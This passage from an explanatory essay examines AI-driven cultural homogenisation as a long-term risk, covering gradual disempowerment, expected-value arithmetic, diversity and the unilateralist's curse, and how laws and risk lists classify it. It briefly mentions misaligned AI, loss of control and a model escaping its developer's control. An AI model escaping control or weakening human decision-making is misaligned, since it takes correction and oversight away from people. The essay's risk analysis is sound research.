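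*Memetic Capture* (2026) connects the two ideas more closely by making culture the starting point. It argues that people use the values they learn from their culture to govern the state and the economy, so a distorted culture produces bad politics. This leads to weak regulation and faster adoption of AI, which distort culture further. The paper's main evidence is the effect of social media on politics. Kulveit and colleagues instead describe culture, the state and the economy as all influencing one another. An AI company might, for example, use its profits to shape both laws and public opinion. If culture does come first, homogenisation would be most dangerous where people were all becoming willing to leave decisions to AI. A more varied world would probably contain some communities that refused, but they might lose out economically to those that did not.

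There is little direct evidence for the whole process. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real conversations with chatbots for signs that users come away with a distorted picture of reality or make value judgements that are not truly their own. Such effects could spread through society if teams of people and AI were more efficient than people alone. But the paper distinguishes these effects from Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, which involves a more permanent and structural loss. It also does not treat deferring to AI as harmful in itself. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) instead traces a gradual loss of control through changes in employment, which are easier to track than changes in who shapes culture. In this scenario, AI displaces workers until people cannot afford their basic needs.

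Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group both include only feedback that makes matters worse, so society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Historically, people have interpreted new technologies in different ways, formed movements and fought over how to use them, so a trend towards disempowerment could stall or reverse. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but they expect economic and military competition to defeat many attempts at restraint. Jedlička's objection is strongest against the idea of a smooth decline. It is a weaker reason to expect safety, since he thinks that conflict over the expected arrival of powerful AI could itself be highly disruptive.

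*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats surviving people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both meaningful influence and any realistic means of regaining it. Resistance would have to preserve at least one of these. A public that disliked AI rule but could still vote it out, strike or switch off the machines would not be permanently disempowered. Viewpoint diversity would help mainly by ensuring that somebody still wanted to use those powers.

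### How much a small permanent loss matters

Some of these catastrophes would destroy nearly all of the future's value and others only part of it. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives a formula for weighing them on one scale:

ΔEV = (Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b)

ΔEV is the change in the expected value of the future if people take action x instead of carrying on as before (the baseline, b). P is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if people do avoid one. The first term, existential impact, measures the benefit of making a catastrophe less likely. The second, trajectory impact, measures how much x improves or worsens the future if no catastrophe happens.

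The strong world government in the essay's example would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0% but make the future 5% worse. If K_b is 1, then P rises from 0.99 to 1 and K falls from 1 to 0.95. The existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 1 = 0.01, and the trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05. The total is −0.04, a loss of 4% of the value of a future without catastrophe. The government would be worth having only if it lowered the future's value by less than 1%.

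The same method can convert a partial cultural loss into an equivalent risk of extinction. Suppose, for illustration, that homogenisation has a 2% chance of permanently making the future 10% worse. The expected loss is 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, or 0.2% of the future's value. Extinction would lose all of that value, so this is about as bad as an extra 0.2 percentage points of extinction risk. A worse culture matters only if civilisation survives, so a 10% chance of some other existential catastrophe would lower the figure to 0.18 points.

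That is close to the 0.16% calculated from the five invented probabilities for the direct route to existential catastrophe. So someone who thinks that route is almost impossible might still have reason to care about homogenisation, but only if the loss lasts. If the future became 10% worse for only 1,000 years out of ten million, the expected loss would be 10,000 times smaller, or 0.00002%.

Some philosophers would reject the comparison because they doubt that partial losses of this kind are likely. If nearly all possible futures are either very good or close to worthless, an action matters mainly through its effect on which kind occurs. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues instead that different societies may divide the future's resources among themselves. If some use their share well and others badly, the total value could fall anywhere between the extremes.

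Others suspect that the effects of anything short of extinction eventually fade, since past empires and religions also once seemed permanent. The essay answers that advanced AI and the settlement of space could make lock-in possible, so its case for worrying about partial losses still depends on those losses being permanent. It does set a lower threshold for concern, proposing that people who care about the distant future should work on any challenge where decisions could change the future's expected value by at least 0.1%. The hypothetical cultural loss would meet that threshold if people could prevent half of it.

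### When sameness makes people safer

Homogenisation could also worsen the other risks. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity has been resilient because its many parts tend to fail in different ways. Rios-Sialer points out that rare events often decide outcomes, and that preparing for unlikely catastrophes requires good models of them. A planner who asked an AI system for possible disasters might get a list of familiar ones that omits an unlikely one that later happens.

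Whether variety makes people safer depends on whether one actor is enough to prevent the harm or enough to cause it. Suppose 100 research groups each have a 5% chance of discovering a hidden danger in a new AI system. The chance that at least one finds it is 99.4% if they work independently, but 5% if they all reason identically. Now suppose 100 laboratories each have a 1% chance of deciding to release a deadly virus. The chance of at least one release is 63% if they decide independently and 1% if they all decide alike, though any release would then involve all 100.

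Variety helps when one success is enough, as in finding a flaw or inventing a vaccine, but it is dangerous when one failure is enough to cause serious harm. Philosophers call one version of this problem the unilateralist's curse. If any of several well-meaning groups can take a risky step alone, the most optimistic group decides for everyone, and each added group makes it more likely that one will be too optimistic.

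Shared norms can also make each person or country less likely to do harm. Nearly every country has joined the treaty against biological weapons, and widespread revulsion at these weapons makes it harder for a government to recruit scientists to build them. AI developers rely on a similar agreement when they all train their models to refuse to help with such weapons. This sameness is useful, but one capable model without the safeguard could undo much of the benefit.

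Similar values might also make war less likely, since countries would have fewer ideological quarrels and might trust one another more easily. But people who share a culture also fight over land and power. Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 even though their monarchs were first cousins and their governments had much in common.

Homogenisation could therefore raise or lower other existential risks. A world where everyone rejected biological weapons but still argued about how to build safe AI would get much of the benefit of both sameness and variety. Language models might push people towards such a world, or they might leave the most dangerous disagreements in place while narrowing the range of ideas for dealing with them. We cannot tell from studies of writing style which is more likely.

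### How laws and risk lists classify it

*California SB 53* (2025), the state's main law on advanced AI, would not count homogenisation as a catastrophic risk. It requires large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. A risk qualifies only if a model could contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A bad medical habit that AI spread and that killed thousands of patients over ten years would normally fall outside this definition.

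The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the EU AI Act, names four systemic risks that they must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Homogenisation is not on the list. Harmful manipulation covers the strategic distortion of beliefs, which is different from millions of people getting similar advice by default.

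Developers who sign the code must also look for other risks, including risks to society as a whole. Homogenisation has some of the features they must watch for. It grows with the number of users, could be hard to reverse, and might contribute to other risks. But a systemic risk must also be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. Researchers found homogenisation in models as old as GPT-3.5, so a developer could argue that it does not qualify as one.

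Bengio and colleagues divide AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and under systemic risks they mainly discuss labour markets and human autonomy. They narrowed the 2026 edition of their report to risks that arise at the frontier of AI abilities, partly to complement the United Nations panel's broader work. That panel, which Bengio co-chairs, names "knowledge and cultural homogenization" as a risk. It attributes the risk to the concentration of AI development, because systems trained on the same large datasets may favour dominant languages and points of view. The panel also warns of too little common ground, because AI could weaken people's shared sense of reality.

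General lists of AI risks are more likely to include homogenisation, though usually as a social harm. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that organises risks from many earlier lists, mentions the homogenisation of cultural experiences in its category "economic and cultural devaluation of human effort". IBM's *Impact on cultural diversity risk for AI*, an entry in the company's risk atlas, classifies it as a non-technical societal risk specific to generative AI. Its example is AI that recommends or helps write books, leaving readers with fewer unconventional voices.

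These classifications reflect the purpose of each list more than the size of the risk. A legislature needs a harm that it can define and trace to a particular company, and cultural change rarely qualifies. This could be a problem if, as Kasirzadeh's distinction suggests, a catastrophe can build up from many small harms, because rules that apply only to single large incidents would not cover it. That possibility is a reason to monitor cultural change, for example by tracking the range of opinions among heavy users, but it does not prove that the change will end in catastrophe.

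### What short timelines imply

If AI transforms the world within a few years, a cultural change that takes generations may come too late to matter much. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks AI could take over AI research and then surpass human experts, perhaps within a few years.

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's effects to arrive over decades, because people and organisations take time to change how they work. They also doubt that superintelligence is imminent.

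The timing of AI that surpasses experts at nearly everything matters a great deal for slow risks. Suppose reliance on language models would take 30 years to make moral values much more alike around the world. If such AI had a 30% chance of arriving each year, the chance of going 30 years without it would be about one in 44,000. If it had a 2% chance of arriving each year, the chance of going 30 years without it would be 55%. Cultural convergence could continue after such AI arrived, but people might lose control of the AI, or a small group might use it to take power, before values became much more alike.

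On the AI Futures Project's timeline, then, misaligned AI, engineered viruses and the seizure of power deserve most of the attention. But some kinds of homogenisation still matter on short timelines. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to speed up cultural change, so a process that would once have taken a generation might take a few years. If a few people soon make decisions that last for centuries, the range of their views will matter more than diversity in the general population. They could quickly come to think alike if they all consulted the same models about how to govern AI.

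If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, there is more time for people's values to converge and for children to grow up with AI advice, but also more time for researchers to measure the change, for new subcultures to form and for governments to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that make society more resilient to harm from AI. Keeping some independent judgement in schools, newsrooms, courts and laboratories would add to that resilience, and would also help if powerful AI arrived sooner than they expect.
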